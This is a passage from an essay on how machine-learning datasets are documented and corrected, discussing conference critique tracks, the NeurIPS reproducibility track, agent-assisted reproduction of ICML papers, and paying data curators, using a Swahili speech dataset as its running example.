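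A California-style summary of the Swahili data might accurately list the 5,000 recordings and their dates, and state that they include personal information but no synthetic speech. Readers would still not learn why the team rejected a third of the Mombasa recordings. Orr's criticism applies to conferences too, since none of the eight NeurIPS fields covers rejected alternatives. A datasheet or the Toronto rubric documents such decisions better, and a log that the team kept during the work would document them better still.

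Conference rules can still be useful, although the objection about reach is correct. Companies report their results on benchmarks that academics publish, so better benchmarks affect companies too. Academic norms can also influence legislation. When California's legislators considered AB 2013, a judiciary committee drew on an academic proposal for documenting AI.

### Correcting errors after publication

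Reviewers have a few weeks to examine a paper, but finding and proving a serious flaw often takes much longer. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose that conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. The track would publish peer-reviewed criticism of earlier papers and link it to the originals, whose authors could respond during the review. Submissions would have to be rigorous, constructive and important to the field.

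Corrections are easy to miss. Researchers have cited the paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, nearly 14,000 times. One of its two authors has publicly stated that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. A critique of another well-known paper, published in the online journal *Distill*, had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

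Such a track could use evidence that nobody has at submission. A linguist might work with the Swahili recordings for a year, find that certain coastal words are always wrong in the transcripts, and publish a correction next to the original paper. But few people would write a critique of an obscure dataset, and Schaeffer and colleagues want to favour criticism of influential work. A critique also cannot restore consent or information that the team never recorded. Critiques need reviewers too, and they can be wrong. In one case Schaeffer and colleagues describe, researchers had to revise a refutation after finding errors in their own experiments.

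NeurIPS took a step in this direction in 2026 by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers retest published claims, an official track (*MLRC 2026*). Papers must first pass review at a journal, so the conference needs to check them only lightly. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment. The track is narrower than the proposal, and a paper showing only that a dataset lacked consent might not fit.

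AI agents are making it much easier to retest published claims. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. An automated judge found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23% of the papers. However, independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a failed test does not prove that a paper is wrong. Missing materials were also a problem. Nobody can retest a claim about data that the authors never released, so later correction depends partly on requiring authors to release their data at submission.

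### Credit, funding and paid curators

A requirement can make authors finish a task before the deadline, but it gives them no reason to maintain the data afterwards. Credit could give them one. The reproducibility challenge faced a similar problem, because conferences favour novel work and a retest offers little that is new. Its organisers responded by publishing the papers in a specialist journal, then in a more prestigious one, and finally by presenting them at NeurIPS. A conference could give similar credit for data maintenance by publishing short, citable papers about major corrections. The Swahili team would then have a reason to redo its 1,400 Mombasa transcripts.

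Funding can help even earlier. A grant with money set aside for curation could pay for annotators from Mombasa before recording starts, whereas a reviewer can only point out later that there were too few. There isn't yet good evidence that either rewards or funding work. NeurIPS explains why it wanted to reward reproducibility work, but not how much the rewards increased it, and no study cited here compares datasets made with and without curation funding.

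The most direct way to address the shortage of volunteers would be to pay curators. An older proposal on an LMU Munich website called for the ACL to pay a full-time employee to maintain its reviewing system, because volunteers alone could not sustain it. The same reasoning applies to data curation. Two readings of every new dataset in the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would take an estimated 834 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. At $60 an hour, that would cost roughly $50,000, or $120 per dataset, which a large conference could probably cover with a small rise in fees.

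Curators' job would not end with the decision, so they could also do things that reviewers cannot, such as helping authors choose a licence, checking the links every year, and handling a speaker's request to withdraw. But $120 pays for reading the documentation, not for examining the data, and a curator who doesn't speak Swahili would still have to hire someone from Mombasa to check the transcripts.
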